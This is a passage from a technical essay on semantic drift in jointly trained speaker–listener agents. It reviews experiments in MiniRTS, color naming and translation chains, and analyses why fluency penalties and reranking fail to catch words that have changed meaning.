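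The limits at 0 and 1 don't change this. The outcome is undecided only while the listener's number is above one half and the first speaker's number is below the second's. During that time the first speaker's number rises and the second's falls, so neither can reach a limit before the two are equal.

With the listener at 0.6, the first speaker at 0.3 and the second at 0.6, the expression comes to 0.1 − 0.212, or −0.112, and drift returns. A second speaker can even make things worse. Suppose each of the two speakers sends the wrong message 70% of the time, so its starting values are 0.3 and 0.7. The listener must then start above 0.78 to keep the English meanings, whereas 0.70 would be enough with only one such speaker. The threshold rises because the listener learns from both games, so it changes faster relative to each speaker and adopts their shared mistake more easily.

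Speakers whose errors offset each other therefore protect a shared listener, and equal starting values guarantee this offset when the speakers' goals are exactly opposed. A developer can make the starting values equal by copying all the speakers from one initial network, as Jacob and colleagues did in the strategy game where they tested the idea.

### A strategy game with 500 human orders

The game is a version of MiniRTS that Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) built to study how one agent can direct another in ordinary language. They describe it in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*. A player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains units and tries to destroy the opponent's base, but can't see the whole map. There are seven types of unit. Peasants gather resources and construct buildings, and catapults demolish buildings. Swordmen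 do well against spearmen, spearmen against cavalry, and cavalry against swordmen. Dragons can fly, and archers are the best defense against them.

Hu and colleagues collected 5,392 games in which two people played together against a computer opponent. One player planned and typed orders, about 14 per game, and the other moved the units. The second player's job was to carry out the orders, not to win, and the first could send a warning when the orders weren't followed precisely. These rules tied the words closely to the actions, because a player who read "build swordmen" had no reason to build anything else, even if spearmen would have been better.

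The speaker and listener first learn from these games by imitation. Jacob and colleagues' speaker picks from the 500 orders that appear most often in the human games, such as "send idle peasant to mine", according to how well each fits the state of the game. Because it can't write its own sentences, its grammar can't degrade in later training, and a fluency penalty would have nothing to correct. Any change in the messages has to be a change in how the agents use them.

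The listener reads the order, sees the state of the game for itself, and chooses an action for every unit. Unlike the two-button listener, it has a way to judge whether an order is a good idea.

The researchers then trained both agents by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The opponents were simple programs that each built one kind of unit and attacked. The jointly trained pairs played under a single set of rules. In the multitask version, one listener played under three sets of rules, with a separate speaker for each. The three speakers started as copies of the same network.

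Each variant of the game reassigns the attacking strengths of the five fighting units, which set how much damage each unit does to each of the others. In variant B, for example, swordmen attack as dragons do in the original game, and in variant C swordmen and spearmen exchange strengths. The best strategy therefore changes from one variant to another, while the orders remain the same 500 sentences.

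### Units named and units built

In their test with orders from a random speaker, Jacob and colleagues kept the cases in which the order contained a verb such as "build" or "train" and the name of a unit, and the listener responded by training a unit. For each unit named, they then tabulated the share of orders that led the listener to train each type of unit.

A listener that always followed orders would have 1 in every diagonal entry, where the unit built matches the unit named, and 0 elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries added up to 2.98 for the jointly trained listener and 1.98 for the multitask listener. The shares for each named unit add up to 1, so if the table covers all seven units, the jointly trained listener built the wrong unit for about 43% of orders on average, and the multitask listener for about 28%.

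The multitask listener was clearly more obedient, but its disobedience total of 1.98 is still large, so multitask training reduced drift without removing it. Jacob and colleagues give no total for the listener after imitation alone, so the share that reward training caused is unknown. Hu and colleagues reported that their imitation-trained listener sometimes acted without instructions, partly because some of the people it learned from had done so. Random orders may also add mismatches unrelated to meaning. For example, spearmen can come only from a barracks, so a listener ordered to train them before it has one may train whatever it can. The difference between the two listeners is better evidence than either total, since both faced the same kind of test.

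Jacob and colleagues attribute the shift of "swordman" towards meaning spearman to spearmen being slightly stronger. Even a small advantage can be enough to move a word. As an invented example, suppose a team wins 50% of its games when it obeys "build swordmen" and 52% when it builds spearmen instead. If a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, the average reward is 0 for obeying and 0.04 for disobeying. The listener will sometimes train spearmen by accident after an order for swordmen, and those games go slightly better on average. Reinforcement learning makes the accident a little more likely each time, and over thousands of games it can become the listener's usual response to the word.

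Here the listener would have a reason to change its reading of "swordman" even if the speaker used the word correctly, because one action earns more reward than the other. In the two-button game, by contrast, the two systems were equally good, and the word's meaning changed because the speaker had started out using it wrongly.

Jacob and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis, and the published rules do not support it directly. In the original game, the damage multipliers for swordmen and spearmen add up to the same total for attack, and the two units also have equal totals for damage taken. If spearmen are stronger, the advantage must come from something else, such as their cost or health, or the way the opponents play. A direct test would be to weaken spearmen and check whether the word's meaning still shifts.

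The multitask listener had less to gain from a fixed misreading, whatever made that misreading useful. It trained on the original rules and on variants B and C, and in variant C the swordmen attack with the spearmen's strengths. Always building spearmen when ordered to build swordmen is unlikely to work equally well under all three sets of rules, while a listener that obeys lets each speaker choose the right unit for its own game. This plausibly explains why the multitask listener stayed closer to the human meanings, and the explanation does not require errors to cancel as exactly as they do in the two-button game.

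### Playing with an unfamiliar speaker

Jacob and colleagues' second test of meaning paired each listener with a speaker it had not trained with. If a pair has developed private meanings, the listener should do worse with an unfamiliar speaker. One of the unfamiliar speakers had learned only from human games, so it used the orders as people do. The others had been trained with reward on variants D, E and F, which neither listener had played. The table gives the percentage of games won, and the first row shows the listeners with their own partners for comparison. "Longer" means three times as many games under each set of rules.

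| Speaker | Rules | Joint | Multitask | Joint, longer | Multitask, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training partner | Original | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| Human games only | Original | 48.4 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Tuned on variant D | D | 74.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Tuned on variant E | E | 57.5 | 72.9 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Tuned on variant F | F | 73.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 92.3 |

The multitask listener did better with every unfamiliar speaker. Its success also depended on sensible orders. On variant D, it won 88.3% of games with the speaker tuned for that variant but 33.2% with a speaker that chose orders at random.

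Part of the multitask listener's lead comes from playing more games. Jacob and colleagues gave each listener the same number of games per set of rules, 15,000 in the standard case, so a listener that trained on three sets played three times as many games in total. A fairer comparison is between the multitask listener after standard training and the jointly trained listener after longer training. The multitask listener still leads in all four cases, but by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, compared with 12 to 15 in the standard columns.

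A listener can also have a higher win rate because it understands orders better or because it handles its units better. After standard training, under the original rules, the multitask listener was 10.8 points ahead when each listener played with its own partner and 12.3 points ahead when both played with the speaker that had learned only from people. Most of the 12.3-point gap therefore seems to come from general skill. The evidence for a difference in meaning is stronger after longer training, when the multitask listener led by only 3.7 points with its own partner but by 8.0 points with the human-trained speaker. This suggests that the jointly trained pair relied more on habits that only the two of them shared.

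The jointly trained pair won more games even though some of its words had changed meaning. The original pair won 30.3% of its games before reward training. Joint training raised that to 65.7%, and longer training to 86.9%. When paired with the human-trained speaker, the jointly trained listener still won 48.4%, well above the original pair, so most of what it had learned was useful with a partner that used English in the ordinary way. A developer looking only at the win rate would not notice the drift.

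Multitask training did not always produce the pair that won most often. On variant H, a pair trained only on H won 82.2% of games, while a multitask pair trained on G, H and J won 79.4%. With longer training, the gap widened, with win rates of 91.4% and 83.5%. A developer who cares only about winning one game may therefore have reason to train on that game alone, even though this allows more drift.

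### The same change in color words

A similar change occurs in games of pure description, where no difference in unit strength rewards it. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) uses the training setup of *NeLLCom-Lex*. In this version of the referential game, the speaker describes one of three colors with a single word. Both agents first learn from about 12,400 rounds that people played in English. They then train together on new sets of colors, with a shared reward equal to the log-probability that the listener gives to the right color. Human color names play no part in this second stage.

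During training, accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, while the average distance between the agents' and humans' typical colors for a word grew from 10.31 to 39.69. These distances are in CIELAB, a numerical description of color in which lightness runs from 0 to 100, so a gap of 40 is easy to see.

Part of that increase could come from a change in vocabulary. The average covers only the words a speaker uses, and reward training raised their number from about 14 to 32. Some of the added words may have been poorly learned from the start. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions in which they repeated examples of rare color words during the first stage until each word had at least 200. Speakers in these versions used about 36 words before reward training and about 43 after. The distance still more than doubled, from 12.15 to 27.11, so new words alone are unlikely to account for the change.

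Repeating the rare words reduced the drift. After reward training, the distance was 39.69 with no repetition, 35.11 when each word had at least 100 examples, and 27.11 when each had at least 200. This fits the two-button game, where a word's starting point also mattered, since the meaning of a firmly learned word is harder to change. The fit is only loose, because the color agents are far more complex than anything the proposition covers.

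Adding listeners did not have the same effect. With no repetition of rare words, the distance rose from 39.69 with one listener to 41.98 with five and 49.19 with thirty. With at least 200 examples of each word, it barely changed, at 27.11, 28.51 and 27.74 for one, five and thirty listeners. The speaker trained with these listeners one after another, and they all played the same game for the same reward, so thirty of them could adopt a new meaning as readily as one. Jacob and colleagues' shared listener had partners with different goals, so a private meaning that worked for one partner could fail for another.

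## Why a fluency penalty cannot see a changed word

Jacob and colleagues' speaker and the color agents could not produce broken English, but a speaker that composes its own sentences can. The fluency penalty, $\beta \log p(m)$, lowers the reward for broken English. It does much less to discourage a fluent sentence in which one word has changed meaning. In an invented example from Lee and colleagues, a speaker under a fluency penalty sends "democracy is a political system" to convey two elephants and a lion.

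Three premises explain why this can happen:

1. The task reward depends only on whether the listener decodes the message.
2. The fluency penalty is a message-only score. Two speakers that send the same sentence get the same penalty, even if they send it about different things.
3. For many pairs of words, a speaker can exchange the two words everywhere and still send nearly the same mix of sentences.

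If all three are true, a speaker that has swapped the meanings of two words earns the same total reward as one that uses them as English does, as long as its listener has made the same swap.

The premises about the reward and the penalty are true by design in the games described so far. The proviso about the listener limits the argument to joint training, since a fixed listener that had learned English well would misread an exchanged word. The premise about exchangeable words is a claim about language and is only partly true.

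### "Red" and "blue" among four objects

Suppose a game has four objects: a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball and a blue ball. Each is the target equally often. One speaker names them in ordinary English, and another uses "red" to mean blue and "blue" to mean red. The table gives invented language-model scores for their messages.

| Target | English speaker | $\log p(m)$ | Swapped speaker | $\log p(m)$ |
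|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | the red cube | −9.0 | the blue cube | −9.4 |
| Blue cube | the blue cube | −9.4 | the red cube | −9.0 |
| Red ball | the red ball | −8.6 | the blue ball | −8.8 |
| Blue ball | the blue ball | −8.8 | the red ball | −8.6 |
| Average | | −8.95 | | −8.95 |

If each speaker plays with a listener that shares its use of the words, both pairs win every round and earn +1. With $\beta = 0.1$, both average 1 − 0.895 = 0.105 after the penalty. The language model slightly favors "red", but this doesn't affect the averages, because the swapped speaker loses 0.4 on the red cube and gets it back on the blue cube. A better language model would change the scores in the table, but the averages would still be equal because the two speakers send the same four sentences equally often.

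The general proof takes a few lines. Let $P(o)$ be the probability that object $o$ is the target, $S(m \mid o)$ the probability that the speaker sends message $m$ about it, and $L(o \mid m)$ the probability that the listener then picks it. Let $\sigma(m)$ be the message $m$ with the two words exchanged. The swapped speaker sends $m$ whenever the English speaker would have sent $\sigma(m)$, and the swapped listener treats $m$ as the English listener treats $\sigma(m)$. The swapped pair's probability of success is

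$$\sum_{o,m} P(o)\, S(\sigma(m) \mid o)\, L(o \mid \sigma(m)).$$

As $m$ runs through all the messages, so does $\sigma(m)$. This sum therefore has the same terms as the English pair's sum, in a different order, and the two pairs succeed equally often.

Let $Q(m)$ be the share of rounds in which the English speaker sends $m$. Under the penalty, the English speaker's average score is $\sum_m Q(m) \log p(m)$, and the swapped speaker's is $\sum_m Q(\sigma(m)) \log p(m)$. These averages are equal if the English speaker sends the "red" and "blue" versions of each sentence equally often, or if the language model gives the two versions the same probability.

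The same reasoning applies to any score based only on the message, such as a grammar checker's output or a person's ratings of how natural each message sounds, made without seeing the objects. It does not apply to Lazaridou and colleagues' measure of semantic drift, which also uses the picture.

Jacob and colleagues did not include a fluency penalty in the two-button game, but adding one does not change the direction of training. Triangles and squares are equally likely, so a speaker that uses the English message with probability $\theta_I$ sends "push red" in a share $\frac12\theta_I + \frac12(1-\theta_I) = \frac12$ of the rounds, whatever $\theta_I$ is. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every speaker's average reward, and a pair that starts at 0.3 and 0.6 still ends up with the meanings swapped.

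*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where one team of agents might use the color blue to signal "play" and another might use red. Both teams score equally well, and training can end with either convention unless something favors one of them, such as the agents' starting point or an extra reward term. A fluency penalty is an extra reward term, but it favors neither of two conventions that produce the same sentences.

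*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced one remedy, which is to relabel each agent's signals at random during training so that the agents learn not to depend on arbitrary labels. This helps separately trained agents work together, but it would be counterproductive here because English words are themselves arbitrary labels, and the developers want to keep them.

The proof shows that the two systems earn the same reward, not that the reward pushes agents away from English. In the four-object game, if only the speaker swapped the words, an English listener would pick the wrong color every time and the pair would earn −1 instead of +1. A pair that starts with firm English meanings therefore tends to keep them. A change in meaning needs another cause, such as errors left over from the first stage of training or an advantage in misreading an order. Once the pair has settled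 on the new meaning, the penalty does not push it back to the old one.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument about language as a whole in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). His example reinterprets the sentence "a cat is on a mat", as Abbott and Hauser explain in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (1995). In situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Other rules cover the other situations, so the sentence is true exactly when it was before. Putnam argued that someone could reinterpret every word this way, so even a complete list of true sentences would not settle what "cat" refers to. Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that something beyond the sentences must connect words to things, and that adding a sentence about the connection cannot replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's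 *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) reports that most philosophers seem to accept this reply, although some still defend versions of Putnam's argument. The reply also applies to agents because a language-model score only relates sentences to other sentences, while comparing the message with the object tests the connection itself. One difference is that Putnam's reinterpretation keeps every sentence true, while the swapped speaker's sentences are false in English.

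### What a swap costs when the words are unequal

Most pairs of words are less evenly matched than "red" and "blue" in the four-object game. One word may be more common, or the two may tend to appear with different neighbors. Swapping such words changes how often the speaker sends each sentence, which can lower the average language-model score.

Suppose the objects differ only in color. Let $q_r$ and $q_b$ be the shares of red and blue targets, and let $p_r$ and $p_b$ be the language model's probabilities for the two color words in the same position in a sentence. Exchanging the words lowers the average score by

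$$(q_r - q_b)(\ln p_r - \ln p_b).$$

The swap lowers the speaker's reward by $\beta$ times this amount, so it raises the total reward only when the gain in task reward is larger. The reduction is large when one color is much more frequent among the targets and the language model also gives that color's name a much higher probability.

Suppose 70% of the targets are red and 30% are blue, and the language model gives "red" twice the probability of "blue". Swapping the two words lowers the average score by 0.4 × 0.693, or 0.277. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the swap is 0.028.

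Suppose also that the listener, partway through joint training, misreads both color words 55% of the time. A speaker that uses English wins 45% of rounds and averages −0.10 in task reward. A speaker that swaps the words wins 55% and averages +0.10. The gain of 0.20 is about seven times the added penalty, so reward training favors the swap. Without the penalty, the swap would increase total reward once the listener misread the words more than 50% of the time. The penalty raises that threshold only to 50.7%.

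Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty for the swap, and in this example a weight above about 0.72 would cancel the gain. But at that weight, two fluent captions with scores of −8 and −12 would differ by 2.9 in reward, while winning and losing a round differ by only 2. The speaker would get a higher reward for a common sentence that fails than for a less common one that succeeds.

The penalty gives more protection when one of the words is rare. Suppose 70% of the targets are red, 1% are mauve and the rest are blue, and the language model gives "mauve" a thousandth of the probability of "red". Swapping "red" and "mauve" lowers the average score by 0.69 × 6.91, or 4.8, which is a penalty of 0.48 at the same weight of 0.1. If the listener misread both words 55% of the time, the speaker would gain only 0.14 from the swap, so it would keep "red". The listener would have to misread them about two-thirds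 of the time before the swap gave a net gain.

A change in the listener alone adds no fluency penalty, however heavily the penalty is weighted. If the listener starts training spearmen in response to "build swordmen", the message stays the same and so does its fluency score.

### Words and the company they keep

The probability a language model gives a color word also depends on the words around it. It should give "a blue fire engine" a much lower probability than "a red fire engine", so swapping the two words brings a larger penalty in a game with many fire engines. Suppose red fire engines make up a fifth of the targets, blue ones never appear, and the language model gives the red version a hundred times the probability of the blue one. Then the swap lowers the average score by 0.2 × 4.6, or 0.92, from the fire engines alone. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.09, more than three times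 as large as in the example with 70% red targets.

But many things have no usual color. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colors. It classified 198 objects, such as carrots, as having one typical color, and 208, such as apples, as having a few. The remaining 115, including shirts and cars, could be almost any color. In a game about shirts, the noun therefore gives a language model little reason to expect "red" over "blue".

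The wrong word can even be more common in text, because people tend not to mention what everyone already knows. Most people agree that bananas are typically yellow, but Paik and colleagues found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. Suppose a language model gives the two phrases probabilities in that ratio, about 4.3 to 1, and 90% of the bananas in a game are yellow. A speaker that swaps the two words raises its average score by 0.8 × 1.46, or 1.17. If its listener has swapped them too, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the speaker's reward is 0.12 higher than an accurate speaker's, so the penalty favors the wrong meaning instead of treating the two equally.

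Phrase counts are only a rough guide to the score of a whole sentence, but Paik and colleagues found a similar bias in language models. They had GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which had learned only from text, fill in the color in sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". Overall, the models' answers followed the color frequencies in text more closely than they followed the human ratings. Even for objects with one typical color, the best version of each model chose that color only 34% to 43% of the time. Current models would probably do much better on such questions, but the problem would remain, because a fluency penalty uses the probability that someone would write a sentence, and people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana".

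### Whether a better language model would help

A perfect language model for the game with 70% red targets would give each message exactly the probability with which the English speaker sends it. The cost of exchanging the words would then be $\beta$ times

$$\sum_m Q(\sigma(m)) \ln \frac{Q(\sigma(m))}{Q(m)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now measuring how far the swapped speaker's mix of sentences is from the English speaker's. It is zero if the two mixes are the same, so even a perfect model cannot detect an exchange of equally common words that appear in the same contexts. With 70% red and 30% blue targets, the divergence is 0.34 and the penalty is 0.034, compared with 0.028 for the weaker model in the earlier example. The better model raises the misreading rate at which the swap becomes worthwhile from 50.7% to 50.8%.

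A stronger language model helps more when messages contain clues that a weak model misses. A weak model might give "red" and "blue" similar probabilities after "he waited at the light until it turned", while a stronger one would give "red" a higher probability. Longer messages contain more of these clues. In a page about a street scene, an agent's color words have to fit stop signs, ripe tomatoes and the sky, and each mismatch lowers the score.

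Longer context can also weaken the penalty, because a language model that reads the whole conversation will probably give "the blue fire engine" a higher probability after seeing the phrase several times. The agents can also avoid the penalty by changing a word only where nothing in the text gives it away. For example, they might call red shirts "blue" and still call fire engines "red". A person reading about the fire engines would see nothing wrong and could trust the word "blue" when it described a shirt.

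A better language model should therefore penalize some changes of meaning much more heavily and still barely penalize others. The experiments below cannot show how many changes would be penalized more heavily, because they used language models that were tiny by current standards.

### English as the middle language

Lee and colleagues chained two translation programs, one from French to English and one from English to German. They first trained the programs on translated talks, then tuned them together on photo captions. Each caption also had an English version, which played no part in the reward, so the researchers could compare it with the first program's English.

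They tested two additions to the reward. The first was a fluency penalty based on $\log p(m)$, and one version took $p(m)$ from a language model trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The second was visual grounding, which used a separate program trained to match photographs with captions and raised the speaker's reward when the English message fitted the photograph that the French caption described. The grounding score therefore depends on both the message and the object. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better, averaged over three training runs in each case that used reward training.

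| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the listener trains on the captions | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and fluency penalty | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, fluency penalty and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Reward training alone cut the English BLEU score by more than half. The fluency penalty recovered about 60% of that loss, far more than grounding did by itself. This is expected because BLEU counts matching words and short phrases, so broken grammar lowers it sharply, and a fluency penalty is good at repairing grammar. Without the penalty, one speaker turned "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" into a message that ended by repeating "table" six times. BLEU cannot distinguish a changed word from a harmless synonym.

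Adding grounding to the penalty raised the score by another 2.02 points. The standard deviation between training runs was 1.25 to 1.91 points, so that gain alone would be weak evidence. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other language models, and grounding raised the English score by 1.1 to 1.2 points each time. Their significance test also favored grounding in all four comparisons, although it used only one run from each condition.

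Of the three other language models, two were trained on image captions, the kind of text the speaker was supposed to write. With these, the penalty alone brought the English score to about 25. A model trained on all the captions and the Wikipedia text together, which Lee and colleagues call much stronger, reached only 23.60. The kind of training text evidently mattered more than the amount. The best result with a penalty alone was still below the original 27.18, and grounding improved on that result.

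During training, the speaker with only the penalty had slightly better language-model scores than the one with both the penalty and grounding, but its English was further from the human captions. A developer who chose between the two by fluency would have picked the one that had drifted more.

The German column is evidence that reward does not have to push agents away from English. The pairs with a fluency penalty produced better German than the pair without one, so staying closer to English did not hurt their performance on the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added terms helped by narrowing the range of languages the agents had to search.

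### Which words came back

Lee and colleagues also checked how often each word in the English references appeared in the speaker's message. The table gives these shares by type of word, for a set of translated talks kept out of training.

| Type of word | Reward alone | With fluency penalty | With penalty and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | .22 | .55 | .62 |
| "To" | .36 | .84 | .88 |
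| Determiners ("the", "a") | .57 | .72 | .74 |
| Nouns | .38 | .39 | .43 |
| Verbs | .17 | .18 | .26 |
| Adjectives | .32 | .21 | .33 |
| Adverbs | .26 | .25 | .29 |

The fluency penalty restored many of the small grammatical words. The speaker reproduced 84% of the uses of "to", up from 36%, and 72% of determiners, up from 57%. Nouns and verbs rose by only one percentage point each, and adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The swap argument predicts this pattern. English grammar largely determines where "to" and "the" belong, so a model trained on text can detect when they are missing, but it cannot determine from the text whether the jacket in a photograph is black.

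The fall in adjectives probably has more to do with leaving words out than with exchanging them. In the example of the old man, the speaker trained on reward alone wrote a jumble that still included "black", and its partner put the color into the German, although it turned the jacket into a shirt. The speaker with the fluency penalty wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", without the color, and the German left it out too. A sentence about a jacket is as fluent without the adjective, and dropping a word usually raises $\log p(m)$. The penalty also narrowed the speaker's vocabulary to 3,819 different words on the same talks, compared with 4,933 after reward training alone. The speaker also overused quotation marks, which are common in its language model's training text but rare in captions.

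Adding grounding brought adjectives back to 33% and raised verbs from 18% to 26%. Nouns rose only from 39% to 43%, so most of the reference nouns were still missing. Part of that gap may have existed before reward training, but Lee and colleagues do not report these shares for the speaker at that stage. Good synonyms also count as misses, and the text comes from talks, whose subjects are often hard to photograph. The table therefore supports the claim that the penalty did little for content words more strongly than the claim that grounding restores their meaning.

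In Lee and colleagues' one clear example of a changed meaning, the speaker wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions. The researchers found no link between the two words in any of the training data, so the agents must have learned it during reward training. The partner translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into correct German about a child sitting on a rock.

That message is also ungrammatical, as is the other example they print, which begins "a punk sits sitting sitting next next". The two messages show that a word can change its meaning under shared reward, but because neither is fluent English, they don't show that a fluency penalty would miss this particular change.

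Lee and colleagues saw such changes less often with the penalty and did not observe any with grounding added. They give no counts for those speakers, so it is unclear how much rarer the changes became. One would expect a reduction, because "punk" is much rarer than "child" in ordinary English and even rarer in captions, so a speaker that keeps using it receives a large penalty. There was also no sign that "child" had taken on the old meaning of "punk", so a simple count of the speaker's words would have shown "punk" becoming suspiciously common. If two equally common words had exchanged meanings, the counts would have stayed the same.

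## Why choosing among fluent sentences does not settle what they mean

With a fluency penalty, reward training can still change the network that writes the sentences. Reranking freezes that network after it has learned from human text and trains only the choice among its sentences. The reward then cannot damage the grammar, but it can still change which sentence goes with which picture.

The method goes back to *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016). Andreas and Klein wanted descriptions that would distinguish two Abstract Scenes pictures, but had only ordinary captions to learn from. Their captioning model sampled 100 sentences about the target picture. A listener model, also trained on captions, scored each sentence by how likely it was to lead to the right picture, and the program sent the highest-scoring one. People who read these messages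 picked the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 64% for plain captions.

Andreas and Klein worried that a search like this might turn up sentences that work on the listener model but "no longer bear any resemblance to human language use". So they multiplied the listener's score, raised to the power 0.98, by the captioning model's probability for the sentence, raised to the power 0.02. This small weight on the captioning model was enough to bring the average fluency rating to 4.8 out of 5, the same as for plain captions. But the raters saw each sentence by itself, so their ratings are a message-only score.

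### How the reranker picks a sentence

Andreas and Klein's program used no reward training. Lazaridou and colleagues replaced its listener model with a component that learns from the game itself. A round goes like this:

1. The captioning model, with its weights frozen, draws 20 candidate sentences about the target picture. It does not take the distractor into account.
2. The reranker turns each candidate into a list of numbers based on which words it contains, ignoring their order.
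3. It compares these numbers with the numbers for the two pictures and gives each candidate a probability of being sent.
4. The listener receives the chosen sentence and picks a picture. The reward of +1 or −1 adjusts the reranker by the REINFORCE rule, which now treats the whole sentence as a single action.

The researchers built two versions. Write $i$ for the target picture, $j$ for the distractor and $p(m \mid i)$ for the captioning model's probability, rescaled so that the 20 candidates add up to 1. In the version called a product of experts, the probability of sending candidate $m$ is

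$$\pi(m) \propto q(m \mid i, j)\; p(m \mid i)^{\lambda_s}.$$

The factor $q$ is the trained part. It merges the two pictures into one list of numbers, scores how well each candidate matches that list, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The researchers tried $\lambda_s = 0$, which leaves the captioning model's probability out of the choice, and $\lambda_s = 1$, which includes it.

The other version is called a noisy channel:

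$$\pi(m) \propto g(i \mid m)\; p(m \mid i).$$

Here the trained factor $g$ scores a candidate message $m$ against each of the two pictures separately, and the two scores sum to 1. The target's score is the speaker's estimate of the probability that the listener will pick the target after hearing $m$. Andreas and Klein's listener model played the same role, but it was trained on captions and then kept fixed.

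The table shows one round with invented numbers and three candidates. In the target picture Mike sits beside a tent, and in the distractor he sits beside a fire. In this example, joint training has already led the reranker to favor a false sentence about a tree.

| Candidate | $p(m \mid i)$ | $q$, which is also $\pi$ when $\lambda_s = 0$ | $\pi$ when $\lambda_s = 1$ | $g$ | $\pi$, noisy channel |
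|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mike is sitting on the ground | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| mike is sitting by the tent | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| the tent is in the tree | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Including the captioning model's probability makes the accurate sentence about the tent the most likely choice, instead of the false one. The noisy channel lowers the false sentence's chances further because $g$ can't exceed 1. A sentence that fits both pictures equally well gets $g = 0.5$, so no candidate can gain more than a factor of two over it from $g$, while $q$ has no such limit.

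### What a choice among 20 sentences can change

Choosing among samples does limit a speaker. If the captioning model writes a certain false sentence about a picture with probability $p$, the reranker can send it only when it turns up among the 20 candidates, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{20} \le 20p.$$

So a sentence can become at most 20 times as common as the captioning model would make it. In the earlier example, the speaker said "the ball is in the tree" for 1 in 100 ground pictures before reward training. A reranker choosing among 20 candidates could raise that to 18 in 100, but not to the drifted speaker's 40 in 100. With 100 candidates, the limit would be 63 in 100. How well reranking protects against drift depends on how rarely the captioning model makes a given mistake and how many candidates the reranker chooses from.

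This limit applies to false sentences, but a private code can also use true ones. A choice among 20 different sentences can carry up to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information, whatever the sentences say, because the listener can learn something from which one was sent. The referential game needs only one bit to identify which of two pictures is the target.

Suppose a speaker and listener settle on a rule unrelated to English, in which a sentence containing "mike" means the brighter picture and one without it means the darker picture. If half of the captioning model's sentences about the target mention Mike, then all or none of the 20 candidates will mention him about twice in a million rounds. In all other rounds the speaker can follow the rule, and every sentence it sends may be fluent and true. The rule works fairly well even with a rarer word. If only a tenth of the sentences mention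 a hat, at least one of 20 candidates will mention it 88% of the time.

The reward doesn't favor a private code over honest description when both win equally often. But many candidate sentences describe something the two pictures share, and a private code can make those sentences win rounds too.

### Selecting by $\log p(m)$ and by $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$

A developer might try to prevent semantic drift by using a language-model score to choose sentences. The two most similar-looking scores, $\log p(m)$ and $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$, protect against it differently.

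Choosing by $\log p(m)$ has the same weakness as the fluency penalty, because the score measures only how probable the message is. When two words are equally common in the same contexts, the score does not favor the correct one.

By Bayes' rule, the score that includes the picture is the message-only score plus a second term:

$$\log p(m \mid i) = \log p(m) + \log \frac{p(i \mid m)}{p(i)}.$$

The added term measures how much the sentence raises the probability of this particular picture. The table uses invented scores for a target picture in which a tent stands on the ground and Mike wears a hat.

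| Sentence | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tent is on the ground | −13.1 | −8.0 | 5.1 |
| the tent is in the tree | −13.3 | −12.5 | 0.8 |
| mike has a hat | −9.5 | −7.5 | 2.0 |

The message-only score hardly separates the tent on the ground from the tent in the tree, while the score with the picture puts them 4.5 apart. Both scores rank "mike has a hat" highest because it is short and common. It is also true of the picture, so neither score gives a reason to reject it, even if Mike also wears a hat in the distractor and the sentence can't help a person choose between the two pictures.

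A caption's score given the picture is only as reliable as the captioning model's link between words and pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues' model described Mike as wearing a hat that Jenny was wearing, and a model that makes this mistake will tend to give the false caption a good score. Using the same model to write and check the candidates makes this worse, because the same errors affect both steps.

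It also matters that the candidates depend on the picture. A general language model that draws sentences without information about the picture might produce "tree" and "ground" equally often, and the limit of 20 times would then rule out very little. Lazaridou and colleagues raise the related problem that samples from a general model such as GPT-2 may not fit the situation at all, leaving the reranker nothing useful to choose from.

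Neither score constrains how the listener interprets a sentence. If the listener learns to connect "mike has a hat" with brightness, the sentence and the picture stay the same, and so does every score that depends only on them. Sullivan and Koller also distinguish text from its interpretation in reasoning models, where one network writes the reasoning and then gives the answer. They count it as drift when the reasoning keeps its usual distribution but the answers that follow it change. Their example is a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model writes the reasoning people would write but answers correctly, Sullivan and Koller conclude that its interpretation of the text has moved away from the original meaning. But the answer might depend very little on the written reasoning, and we can't tell which is the case from the text alone.

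### How well people understood the messages

Lazaridou and colleagues tested all their speakers on 1,000 pairs of similar pictures. Each speaker's messages went to three kinds of listener: the one trained alongside it, the fixed listener trained on human captions, and people, who gave 400 judgments per speaker. The figures are shares of correct choices, and guessing would give 0.50.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
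|---|---|---|---|
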